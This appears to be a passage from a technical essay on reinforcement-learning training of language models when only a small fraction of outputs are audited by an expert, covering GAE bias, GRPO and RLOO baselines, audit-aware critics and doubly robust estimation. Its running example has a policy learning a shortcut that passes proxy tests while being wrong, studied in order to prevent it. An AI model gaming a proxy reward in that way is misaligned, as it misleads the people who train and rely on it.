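Yuan and colleagues defend the separate values of λ with a short derivation, from which they conclude that using "an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias" to the policy gradient. The coding example above contradicts this conclusion, which implies that a critic trained on rare audits could do no systematic harm at any λ.

The derivation rewrites GAE as a weighted average of estimates minus V̂(sₜ). Each estimate adds the rewards from some number of tokens to the critic's prediction at the state reached. The derivation then drops V̂(sₜ), which is correct because that term is a baseline. This proves that the baseline is harmless, but the proof doesn't cover the critic's predictions at later states, which remain in the average and depend on the chosen token.

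As an extreme case, suppose λ = 0 and the "value function" counts the commas in the text. Before the last token, every comma then has an advantage of 1 and every other token has an advantage of 0, so the policy would learn to write commas.

For a fixed policy, the critic's targets have the same ideal solution at any λ, the true values, so training the critic with a different λ doesn't by itself give the policy a wrong goal. The bias comes from the gap between the critic's estimates and the true values. The paper's results are consistent with this, since replacing a badly initialized critic with a better one prevented the collapse.

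### Length-adaptive λ

A fixed λ treats short and long outputs very differently. At λ = 0.95, the first token of a 20-token answer gets 38% of the final reward, while the first token of a 1,000-token answer gets practically none. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up to VC-PPO, therefore let λ depend on the length l of the output:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on then add up to about αl, a fixed multiple of the output's length. For a token with a fraction f of the output still to come, the final reward has a weight of

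(1 − 1/(αl))^(fl) ≈ e^(−f/α)

The reward's weight is smallest at the first token, where it is about e^(−1/α) for any long output, so α sets the minimum weight.

Together with several other changes, this raised the AIME 2024 score of the same base model from 5 with ordinary PPO to 60. When one change at a time was removed from the full system, the score fell to 45 without length-adaptive λ, 33 without the separate λ for the critic, and 11 without the critic's early training. The system had seven changes, and these three drops alone add up to 91 points, far more than the total gain of 55, so the effects of the changes depend on each other.

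In the coding example, the audits need a weight above one third, which they have in the part of the output where f is below α × log 3, or about 1.1α. The table applies this to several values of α from the literature, including those used in experiments by Qi and colleagues and in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026).

| α | Source | Weight at the first token | Where the audits win |
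|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *VAPO* | 0.000000002 | last 5% |
| 0.1 | Wei and colleagues | 0.00005 | last 11% |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.08 | last 44% |
| 0.5 | Wei and colleagues | 0.14 | last 55% |
| 1.5 | Wei and colleagues | 0.51 | everywhere |

The original setting, α = 0.05, gives λ = 0.98 in a 1,000-token output, which extends the audits' reach only from 21 tokens to 54. For outputs shorter than 400 tokens, it gives a λ below the usual 0.95. With α = 0.5, the policy still learns the shortcut in the first 45% of the output. Only α = 1.5 puts the proper approach ahead throughout the output, and at the first token that lead is just 0.16 instead of the true 0.6.

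Even α = 1.5 is safe only for this example. If the shortcut scored 0.6 higher on the proxy and the proper approach scored 0.3 higher on the true reward, the audits would need a weight above two thirds to outweigh the proxy. Their weight would be too low in the first 39% of the output, so the proxy would outweigh them there.

Another repair is to bootstrap in fewer places. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) divides the output into segments and uses the critic's predictions only at their boundaries, so λ applies once per segment instead of once per token. With λ = 0.95 and 20 boundaries to go, the reward keeps a weight of 36%, just above the one-third required in the example. Like a larger α, this gives the final reward more weight, but it doesn't correct a critic that has learned the proxy.

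### The price of λ = 1

Setting λ = 1 removes the bias entirely, which seems to suit rare audits, but it has had mixed results in experiments with full rewards. In VC-PPO, it lowered the AIME score by 12 points compared with λ = 0.95. Qi and colleagues found that λ = 1 trained more slowly than λ = 0.99 or α = 0.4 but avoided the drop in test scores that followed an early peak at λ = 0.99. Before they limited the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, training was stable with λ = 1 but not with λ = 0.99. Wei and colleagues compared λ = 1 with α = 1.5 in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged runner move forward. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.004 at every batch size. They also found that heavy bootstrapping moved the gradient further from its true direction as training went on.

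All of these critics learned from a reward on every output, so their predictions were useful enough to justify some bias. A critic trained on only a handful of audits is less useful, which favors λ = 1 or a large α. *Darwin Mobile Agent* gives some support for this from a related situation, in which a system crash cut an attempt short. The standard approach in theory is to use the critic's prediction in place of the missing outcome, but assuming a value of zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate.

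Even with λ = 1, the audits can also lose influence if the program rescales the advantages afterwards. Qi and colleagues point out that many versions of PPO subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide them by the batch's standard deviation, and warn that this amplifies noise when the advantages are small. When audits are rare, it also favors the proxy. In the running example, 60% of 512-output batches contain no correction, and their proxy-filled rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A single correction raises this to about 4.4, so the program divides the advantages in that batch by a number about nine times as large. Averaged over many batches of equally long outputs, the corrections keep only about 15% of their proper weight relative to the proxy. In the coding example, they must keep a third to prevent the policy from learning the shortcut, so the policy would learn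 it even at λ = 1.

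## What critic-free methods gain and what they pay in variance

With λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, and a baseline doesn't have to come from a neural network. Critic-free methods have the model write several outputs for the same prompt and compare each one's reward with the others'. This avoids bias from critic errors and reduces the memory needed for training. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that a critic and its optimizer take up 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. But the model has to write more outputs per prompt, and every token in an output gets the same advantage, so training treats a good step in a failed solution the same as the mistake that caused the failure.

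### Two baselines from one group

Suppose the model writes G outputs to a prompt, with rewards r₁, …, r_G. The *leave-one-out* baseline for output i is the average reward of the others:

bᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, uses this baseline. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models and credits the idea to 2019 work by Kool and colleagues. The model generates the outputs independently, so bᵢ doesn't depend on the tokens in output i. Subtracting bᵢ therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, by the same proof as for any other baseline.

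Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead subtracts the average of the whole group, including output i. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace the method to the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing it. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits this step.

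The group average seems to break the rule for baselines, because it contains the reward of the output it judges. But that reward makes up 1/G of the average, and the other outputs contribute bᵢ(G − 1)/G. Hence

rᵢ − (1/G) Σⱼ rⱼ = ((G − 1)/G) (rᵢ − bᵢ)

Every advantage is smaller than in RLOO by the same factor, 15/16 for a group of 16. The gradient therefore keeps its direction, and a slightly higher learning rate would restore its size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, accordingly recommends starting with plain GRPO and predicts only a modest difference from RLOO.

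Zhou and colleagues show that the leave-one-out gradient is also an average over all pairs of outputs, in which the pair yᵢ and yⱼ contributes

½ (rᵢ − rⱼ) (∇ log π(yᵢ) − ∇ log π(yⱼ))

A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. Any other pair makes the output with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely.

### A group of 16 with rare audits

In the running example, 95% of groups of 16 contain no audited success. All their rewards and advantages are zero, so they contribute nothing to the policy gradient. With full auditing, only 0.3% of groups would contain no success. On average, only 1.5 of the 32 groups in a batch of 512 outputs affect the policy.

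Almost all the remaining groups contain exactly one audited success. The average reward in such a group is 100/16 = 6.25, so the audited success gets an advantage of +93.75 and each of the other 15 outputs gets −6.25. Typically, four or five of those 15 are correct outputs that nobody audited, and the update makes them less likely along with the wrong ones.

Suppose 5 of the 16 outputs are correct. With full auditing, 55 of the 120 pairs of outputs would have different rewards, each comparing a correct output with a wrong one. With a single audited success, only 15 pairs would have different rewards, and 4 of those would compare the audited success with another correct output.

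This is still right on average, because the expert could have audited any of the correct outputs. Over many groups, a correct output gets an average advantage of (15/16) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.66 and a wrong one gets (15/16) × (0 − 0.3) = −0.28, the same as with full auditing. The whole difference between these two averages comes from the 1% of cases in which an expert audits the correct output, so a single step provides very little information about which outputs are good.

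With proxy-filled rewards, 98% of groups contain no correction, so the policy learns only from the proxy in those groups. In most of the remaining 2%, one wrongly accepted output has a reward of −99, which lowers the group average to about −5.8. Every other output then gets a positive advantage, including those that the proxy correctly rejected.

A common remedy for groups without a signal is *dynamic sampling*, which *What Broke & Why* recommends when such groups become frequent. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) describes a form in which the model keeps answering a prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. If q is the chance of a success, this takes 1/(q(1 − q)) − 1 outputs on average. If q is 0.3 with full auditing, the average is about 4 outputs, but zero-filled rewards lower q to 0.003 and raise the average to 333.

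### How much noise an ordinary baseline can remove

Most of the noise in these groups comes from the audit coin. For a correct output, the coin adds a variance of 99. An ordinary baseline can't reduce this variance, because it shifts both possible rewards by the same amount. Wrong outputs get 0 whether or not they are audited, so the variance from the coin averages 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 over all outputs.

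The second moment of the zero-filled reward, meaning the average of its square, is 30. A baseline can therefore lower it by at most 0.3, or 1%. Using the true value of 0.3 as the baseline lowers it from 30 to 29.91, or by 0.3%. With full auditing, the same baseline would lower the second moment from 0.30 to 0.21, or by 30%.

More generally, an ordinary baseline can remove at most a fraction p of the second moment, where p is the audit probability. This limit applies even to a perfect critic that predicts the value at every token, because its predictions don't depend on whether an audit happens. Only a baseline that uses that information can do better.

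A baseline estimated from a small group can add noise. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2021) proves that the leave-one-out gradient has the variance it would have with the true average as the baseline, plus a term for the error in estimating that average. For the squared advantage, the extra term is Var(Y)/(G − 1), where Y is the training reward and G is the group size.

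| Baseline | Average squared advantage, full auditing | Average squared advantage, zero-filled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 30.00 |
| True value | 0.210 | 29.91 |
| Leave-one-out, 16 outputs | 0.224 | 31.90 |
| Leave-one-out, 64 outputs | 0.213 | 30.38 |

The group baseline removes a quarter of the noise when every output is audited. When audits are rare, a baseline from a group of 16 outputs increases the noise by 6%, and the baseline reduces the noise only if the group has more than 333 outputs. Without a baseline, training would make audited successes more likely and ignore all other outputs.

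This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' proof that GRPO beats having no baseline and that, for large groups, its gradient is as accurate as one that uses the true value. Their result ignores terms that shrink with the square of the group size, and they consider DeepSeekMath's groups of 64 outputs large enough to justify ignoring them. When audits are rare, these terms are larger than the entire benefit of the baseline.

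For a fixed total number of outputs, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the gradient's error has one term proportional to the group size G, because larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, and another proportional to 1/G, from the noisy baseline. The best G is the square root of the ratio of the second coefficient to the first. Rare audits multiply the second coefficient by about 142 and don't change the first, so the best group would be about 12 times as large, or 190 outputs instead of 16. Dropping the baseline removes the second term.

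A standard critic can therefore reduce variance by much more than 1% in this setting only by bootstrapping, which lets its errors bias the policy. At λ = 0.95, for example, the coin's variance falls by 88% for the token 21 positions before the last.

### One output per prompt

Some recent methods avoid groups of attempts for practical reasons. An agent may need minutes for one attempt and hours for another, and a group isn't complete until its slowest attempt ends. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) uses single attempts because repeated ones take a lot of resources when each involves many steps in a software sandbox. It presents this as an engineering trade-off, not as evidence that single attempts are better in general.

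Without a group, the baseline can come from earlier outputs to the same prompt. Xu and Ding estimate each prompt's success rate from eight initial outputs, then move the estimate a fraction of the way toward each new reward. The fraction depends on how much the policy has changed since it last answered the prompt, so that the estimate covers roughly the last 8 to 25 outputs. They compute the advantage using the estimate from before the update.

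The experiments trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with a Python tool and compared this method with GRPO at 8 outputs per prompt. In GRPO, the share of outputs in groups without a signal rose from about 60% to over 80%, even though every output had a reward. The running baseline removed nearly half of the variance of the raw rewards. After training with this method, a majority vote over 32 attempts was right on 63.8% of the test problems, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. The average accuracy of single attempts was almost the same, at 56.0% for this method and 55.7% for GRPO.

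A second test was much less favorable. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used the average of each prompt's last eight rewards as a baseline when training a 30-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The training achieved very little. The model's score fell from 80.4% to 79.8% on AIME 2025 and rose from 53.3% to 55.3% on BeyondAIME, another set of competition problems.

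When audits are rare, a baseline estimated from only a few recent outputs is useless. With zero-filled rewards, an estimate from 8 to 25 outputs has a typical error of 0.8 to 1.4, although the true value is 0.3. It would need about 170 outputs to the same prompt to reduce the noise at all, and by then the policy would probably have changed, leaving the estimate out of date. When Hou and colleagues changed the rewarded writing style during training, a running average over the last 128 rewards adapted more slowly than a critic did.

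SAO samples one output per prompt and uses a critic. It trains the critic in advance on a large amount of data, then updates it twice for every policy update. SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and 74.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 93.5% and 70.8% for GRPO with the same rule for discarding outdated tokens. SAO was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

The critic's early training may be essential to this. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced a version of the method without that step and found that this version consistently trailed GRPO early in training, because the critic was still inaccurate. The paper therefore starts with groups and switches to single outputs once the critic is good enough. With rare audits, that switch would come much later, and updating the critic twice on the same batch adds no audits.

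### What extra continuations would cost in audits

VinePPO's extra continuations estimate values more precisely than a running average does. The gradient is unbiased even with one continuation per step, but with the default of nine, the estimate of a value of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.15 if every continuation gets its true reward. The table shows what it would take to reach the same accuracy for an output with ten steps.

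| Rewards for the continuations | Continuations per output | Audits per output |
|---|---|---|
| An audit for every continuation | 90 | 90 |
| Zero-filled, 1% audited | about 12,800 | 128 |
| Proxy-filled, 1% audited | about 4,300 | 43 |

If an expert audited every continuation, the 1,000 or so audits in a run of 100,000 outputs would cover only 11 outputs. Li and colleagues also point out that the resources required grow as outputs get longer.

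Using fewer continuations would require fewer audits but give less reliable values. *ForkGRPO* (2026) measured this for a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes rather than from left to right. On school math problems, the estimated change in value between neighboring states had the same sign as a reference estimate 74% of the time with 2 continuations per state, 92% with 8, and 95% with 16. The reference was the average of 32 continuations that included the smaller samples, so the true agreement is probably lower. Even with 8 continuations per state, an output with ten steps would need 80 audits.

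### When a critic is worth having

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues published a comparison of PPO and GRPO based on more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They wanted to know when a critic's lower variance outweighs its bias. They considered only the gradient's direction, because popular optimizers largely ignore its size.

Let g be the true policy gradient and ĝ the estimate from a single output. Two numbers describe an estimator:

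c = cos(E[ĝ], g)

ν = Var(ĝ)/‖E[ĝ]‖²

The *alignment* c is 1 if the average estimate points in exactly the right direction. The *noise scale* ν is the variance relative to the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of B outputs, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is approximately

c/√(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce the noise, but they can't raise the cosine above c. GRPO without division by the standard deviation has an alignment of 1, since the factor (G − 1)/G affects only the gradient's length. PPO with bootstrapping usually has a lower alignment and a lower noise scale. If PPO leads at small batch sizes, GRPO overtakes it at

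B* = (c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO)/(c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

As an invented example, suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. PPO then gives the better direction up to a batch size of about 4,300, and GRPO is better above that. If the numerator is negative, GRPO is better at every batch size.

Wei and colleagues tested this on the pendulum and the two-legged runner, on math with Qwen2.5-3B, and on computer terminal tasks with Qwen3.5-4B. The control tasks lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions and gave a single reward at the end. Terminal tasks could take up to 64 turns. PPO used length-adaptive λ, where a smaller α means more bootstrapping. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO led or tied. A difference counts as a lead if it exceeds two standard errors.

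| Task | PPO with α = 0.1 | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| Runner, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
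| Runner, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| Runner, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Math | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

Critics helped most with small batches, long tasks and light bootstrapping. In math with batches of 4, the best version of PPO scored 43.0% and GRPO scored 40.3%. With batches of 1,024, GRPO scored 48.3%, PPO with heavy bootstrapping scored 46.3%, and PPO with the two lighter settings scored about 48%. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

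Compute use followed the same pattern. On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. PPO's figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours spent training the critic in advance. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

For the control tasks, the team also measured the gradients directly, using about two million attempts to estimate each true gradient. The cosine formula fit well, with a median error of 0.003 for the runner and 0.015 for the pendulum. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as the runner's tasks grew from 5 to 200 actions, and from 13 to 533 for the pendulum. For the runner, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. The results support the theory well in these tasks, although a critic doesn't always reduce noise.

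The evidence for language models is weaker. Each setting used one starting model, and the terminal results come from one training run per configuration. The team didn't measure alignment or noise scale in the terminal tasks, and the language-model runs used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. Math and terminal tasks also differ in much more than length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length.

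### How rare audits might move the crossover

Every output in these runs had a reward, so we can only infer the effect of rare audits from the formula. In the running example, zero-filled rewards have about 142 times the variance of the true rewards, while the true gradient stays the same. GRPO's noise scale should therefore grow by roughly that factor. If PPO's noise scale grew equally and its alignment didn't change, the crossover batch size would also grow by that factor. In math, GRPO would then need batches of about 146,000 outputs instead of 1,024 to overtake PPO with heavy bootstrapping.

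This would be a strong case for critics if the critic didn't have to learn from the same rare audits, which will probably lower its alignment. Wei and colleagues trained the critic in advance on 3,200 outputs for math and 16,000 for the terminal tasks. With an audit probability of 0.01, only about 32 and 160 of those outputs would be audited. Their critics also saw the reference solution or the grading tests, which often don't exist for work that needs an expert audit. In math, though, removing this extra information changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

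The invented example shows how much the alignment matters:

| Audits | PPO's alignment | PPO's noise scale | GRPO's noise scale | GRPO is better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 0.8 | 1,000 | 4,000 | about 4,300 |
| 1% of outputs | 0.8 | 142,000 | 568,000 | about 615,000 |
| 1% of outputs | 0.6 | 142,000 | 568,000 | about 98,000 |
| 1% of outputs | 0.4 | 142,000 | 568,000 | every batch size |

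With these noise scales, PPO loses its advantage at small batch sizes once its alignment drops below 0.5. If the critic has learned a misleading proxy, the alignment could be negative, and larger batches would then make the policy move more reliably in the wrong direction. Heavy bootstrapping could keep PPO's noise scale from growing as much as GRPO's, which would favor PPO as long as its alignment did not drop.

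With λ = 1, PPO has the same alignment as GRPO. Even a perfect critic would then reduce the noise by only about 6% compared with GRPO using groups of 16, so neither method should clearly outperform the other.

In the invented example, rare audits reduce the expected cosine for a batch of 512 from 0.34 to 0.03 for GRPO, and from 0.47 to 0.05 for PPO if its alignment stays at 0.8. The choice of method therefore matters much less than the information lost by auditing so few outputs. These cosines are rough guides, because the formula assumes that the gradient's length is similar from batch to batch. With zero-filled rewards, a fifth of such batches contain no audited success, so GRPO's gradient for them is zero.

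## Baselines and critics that make better use of each audit

An ordinary baseline removes at most 1% of the noise in the running example because it doesn't depend on whether the expert checked the output. The training program already has this information when it computes the advantages, and can use it as long as the average gradient stays the same.

### Subtracting the baseline only from audited outputs

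The simplest way is to multiply the baseline by Z/p, just like the reward:

Âₜ = (Z/p)(r − V̂(sₜ))

With this *audit-aware baseline*, every unaudited output has an advantage of exactly zero. If V̂ is 0.3, an audited success gets 70 and an audited failure gets −30. An ordinary baseline would give that failure −0.3, the same as an unaudited output, so the expert's finding would make no difference.

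This is unbiased. For a fixed output, Z/p averages 1 over the coin flip, so the advantage averages r − V̂(sₜ), as with full auditing. V̂ then cancels when averaged over the policy's choices, as any baseline does, even if it is inaccurate, provided it doesn't depend on the token being judged. The audit probability can differ between outputs, because Z/p still averages 1 for each, as long as the program uses the right p for each audited output.

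Let e be the critic's error, V̂ − V. Since Z² equals Z, the average squared advantage is

E[Â²] = E[(r − V̂)²]/p = (Var(r) + e²)/p

The table compares this with an ordinary baseline when the critic is exact.

| Success rate | Ordinary baseline | Audit-aware baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.99 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 29.91 | 21.0 |
| 0.9 | 89.2 | 9.0 |

The reduction is about equal to the success rate, so it is small on hard prompts and large on easy ones. It also grows within an output as success becomes more likely. For example, the value may rise from 0.3 at the start of a proof to 0.9 near the end.

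The audit-aware baseline has the weakness that it multiplies the critic's squared error by 1/p. If an audited success has just pushed the critic from 0.3 to 10.27, the average squared advantage is about 130 with an ordinary baseline and almost 10,000 with an audit-aware one. With the same critic, the audit-aware baseline is better exactly when the prediction lies between 0 and 2V, so on a prompt with a success rate of 0.05, a prediction of 0.15 is enough to make it worse than the ordinary baseline.

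An accurate critic also partly protects against a wrong audit probability. Suppose long and short outputs both succeed 30% of the time, but the expert skips half of the long outputs in the audit and the program still divides by an audit probability of 0.01. With zero-filled rewards and an ordinary baseline of 0.3, long outputs have an average advantage of −0.15, so the policy learns to write short ones. With the audit-aware baseline, their average advantage is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0, which is correct. If the critic predicted 0.1 instead, long outputs would average 0.1 and short ones 0.2, so the policy would again favor short outputs.

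Recommender systems face a similar problem when they learn from records of an older policy. They weight each recorded reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, and this ratio plays the role of Z/p. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, subtract the baseline inside the weight and derive the constant that minimizes the gradient's variance. The same reasoning gives the best constant for audits:

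b* = E[‖∇ log π‖² r/p] / E[‖∇ log π‖²/p]

The best baseline is an average reward that gives more weight to outputs with large gradients and small audit probabilities, so it is not always the true value. In simulated recommendation tasks, this baseline lowered the gradient's variance and made learning substantially faster.

### Training the critic on audited outputs

An audit-aware baseline needs an accurate critic, and targets of 0 and 100 are a poor way to train one. The critic can instead learn from the true rewards of audited outputs, with 1/p as a weight in the loss:

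L = E[ (Z/p)(V̂(sₜ) − r)² ]

Averaged over the coin flip, this loss equals the squared error with full auditing, so the best prediction is still the true value. The factor of 100 now multiplies the loss rather than appearing in the target. If every output has the same audit probability, the factor is constant and the program can drop it, which leaves ordinary critic training on the audited outputs alone.

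The critic's targets then never exceed 1, so the Huber loss no longer treats successes as outliers, classification losses can use bins between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss can't diverge. Explained variance also becomes interpretable again when computed on audited outputs, where a perfect critic scores as high as it would with full auditing.

The saving in audits depends on the success rate. Estimating a value of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 21 audits instead of 30. For a value of 0.9, it takes 9 instead of 89.

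But the critic still has very few labels, and a network with billions of parameters can easily memorize the 1,000 or so audits from a run of 100,000 outputs. Reusing old audits helps somewhat, but their outputs came from an earlier policy, and repeated passes make memorization more likely. As with any critic, the program must compute a batch's advantages before training the critic on that batch.

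Unequal audit probabilities cause a further problem. Suppose the proxy accepts 40% of outputs, three quarters of them correct, and rejects the rest, all of them wrong. The program audits 2.35% of accepted outputs and 0.1% of rejected ones, which uses the same total budget. Out of 100,000 outputs, the expert checks 940 accepted and 60 rejected ones. Without weights, the critic would learn a value of 0.705, the success rate among audited outputs, instead of 0.3. With weights of 1/p, each audited rejection counts 1,000 times and each audited acceptance about 43 times, so 60 audits carry 60% of the total weight. If all rewards were equally noisy, the 1,000 audits would be only about as informative as 162 equally weighted ones. The program can drop the weights if p depends only on the prompt, because every output that passes through a given state has the same p.

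### Predicting the reward of a finished output

The audit-aware baseline and the proxy-filled reward are special cases of one formula. Let h be any prediction of a finished output's true reward, and let b be a baseline for the current state:

Âₜ = h + (Z/p)(r − h) − b(sₜ)

With h = m, this is the proxy-filled reward minus a baseline. With h = b = V̂, the first and last terms cancel and leave the audit-aware baseline. For a fixed output, the average is r − b and the coin adds a variance of (r − h)²(1 − p)/p. Averaging over outputs gives

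E[Â²] = E[(r − b)²] + ((1 − p)/p) E[(r − h)²]

When audits are rare, a good grader of finished outputs helps far more than a good critic of unfinished ones. With p = 0.01, the last term is multiplied by 99, so a squared error in h adds 99 times as much as the same squared error in b. Even a perfect value function used as b lowers the first term only from 0.30 to 0.21. The last term is 29.7 with zero-filling, 20.8 if h is the value function, and 4.95 if h is a proxy that is wrong on 5% of outputs.

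The next table sets b to the true value of 0.3. Each proxy accepts every correct output and errs only by accepting some wrong ones. The last column shows how many fully audited outputs would give an average as precise as the one from 1,000 outputs with ten audits.

| Prediction h | Average squared advantage | Ten audits are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-filled) | 29.91 | 7 |
| The value, 0.3 | 21.00 | 10 |
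| Proxy, wrong on 10% | 10.11 | 21 |
| Same proxy, calibrated | 7.64 | 28 |
| Proxy, wrong on 5% | 5.16 | 41 |
| Same proxy, calibrated | 4.45 | 47 |

In the second row, the program could discard the 990 unaudited outputs and train on the ten audited ones with the same precision. Unaudited outputs help only when h predicts their rewards better than the value does.

This affects how many outputs to audit in the first place. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, show that reward noise with an average of zero leaves the basic policy gradient unbiased and adds a variance that falls with the number of outputs. They then ask whether a fixed budget should buy many noisy rewards or fewer precise ones. For audits, the formula above gives an answer. Let E be the mean squared error of h, and suppose an audit costs C times as much as writing an output. The variance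 for a given budget is smallest at

p = √( E / ((Var(r) − E) C) )

If the proxy is wrong on 5% of outputs and C = 1,000, the best audit probability is about 1.8%. If E is at least as large as Var(r), it is best to write fewer outputs and audit all of them.

### When a proxy makes things worse

A proxy can also add noise. On a prompt with a success rate of 1%, zero-filling gives a coin variance of only 0.99, because predicting failure is nearly always right. A proxy that wrongly accepts another 5% of outputs raises the variance to 4.95. In simulations from *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025), sufficiently biased predictions made confidence intervals wider than those from weighting the labeled cases alone.

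Calibration fixes this. In the running example, 75% of accepted outputs are correct, so h should be 0.75 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones. On the hard prompt, one accepted output in six is correct, and setting h to 1/6 lowers the coin variance to 0.83. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends post-hoc calibration and notes that a poor prediction function can lose much of the possible gain but adds no bias.

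Another option is to predict the proxy reward and its correction separately. Let M̂(s) predict the proxy reward from a state and D̂(s) predict the correction r − m. The advantage is then

Âₜ = m − M̂(sₜ) + (Z/p)(r − m − D̂(sₜ))

The data for both predictors is easy to learn from. M̂ can learn from the proxy score of every output, and D̂ learns from audited outputs, where its targets are −1, 0 or 1. Neither predictor depends on the token being judged, so the advantage is unbiased.

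The correction predictor matters most where the policy exploits the proxy. In the earlier example, the code always passes the tests but is correct only 10% of the time, so the proxy is wrong on 90% of outputs and the average squared advantage is about 89. If D̂ has learned that the correction averages −0.9 here, that figure falls to 9. In the running example, the proxy's mistakes are spread more thinly, and D̂ lowers the average squared advantage only from 10.1 to 9.1.

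### Doubly robust estimation

Statisticians call h + (Z/p)(r − h) *augmented inverse-probability weighting*. It is the best-known example of a *doubly robust* estimator, which is correct on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. If the program divides by p̂ while the true audit probability is p, the error in the average reward is

(p/p̂ − 1)(E[r] − E[h])

Suppose half of the audits are lost at random. The average zero-filled reward is then 0.15 instead of 0.30. With the running example's proxy, which averages 0.4, the estimate is 0.35. With the calibrated proxy, it is exactly 0.30, because the second factor is zero. This protection fails if the losses depend on the true reward in ways that h doesn't capture, for example if the expert gives up on correct outputs more often than on wrong ones.

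Reinforcement learning mostly uses doubly robust estimators to evaluate a policy from old data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the value model affects their variance only through its error, so a more accurate model lowers the variance. With random audits, the program sets the audit probability p itself, so the model's predictions mainly reduce variance, and the estimator's robustness to a wrong p is a safeguard against mistakes in the audit process.

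*Prediction-powered inference* is a more recent name for a closely related method that combines a small labeled sample with machine predictions for a much larger one. *PPI++* (2023) connects it to augmented inverse-probability weighting with a known labeling rate. The original version assumes every case is equally likely to be labeled, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that its estimates may be wrong if the chance of being labeled depends on visible features. A program that audits suspicious outputs more often must therefore divide by each output's own audit probability, not by the average audit rate.

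### Keeping an audit out of its own prediction

All of this assumes that h would be the same whether or not the coin selects the output for audit. A predictor fitted on the same audits used to correct it violates this assumption. In the extreme case, it memorizes the audited rewards, so every correction r − h is zero and the policy trains on the predictions alone.

Milder cases matter too. A batch of 512 outputs contains about two audits of accepted outputs. Suppose the program calibrates the proxy by setting h for accepted outputs to the average reward in k such audits. For an audited output i,

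rᵢ − h = ((k − 1)/k)(rᵢ − average of the other k − 1)

With two audits, each correction is half as large as it would be if h came from the other audit. GRPO's group average introduces the same factor, but does no harm because it shrinks the whole advantage. Here the factor shrinks the correction but not the proxy's part of the advantage, so the policy update gives the proxy too much weight.

Ameur and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data, a method called *cross-fitting*. They choose the split independently of the audits, so their estimate is unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong. A training run can more simply use predictors fitted only to earlier batches. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this when estimating an average human label from a stream of texts. Old predictors may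 fit the current policy less well, but this adds noise, not bias.

The same predictions can guide which outputs to audit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward given everything visible about an output. For a fixed budget and the best possible h, the variance is smallest when the audit probability is proportional to σ. In the running example, rejected outputs are always wrong, so σ is zero for them and the audits should go to accepted outputs. With a calibrated proxy, auditing 2.35% of accepted outputs and 0.1% of rejected ones lowers the coin variance from 7.4 to 3.1.

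The gain disappears quickly if the proxy is less reliable than it seems. If it also wrongly rejected 1% of all outputs, these alone would add about 10 to the variance, because the rare audits of them would each have a weight of 1,000. With uniform audits, they would add only about 1.

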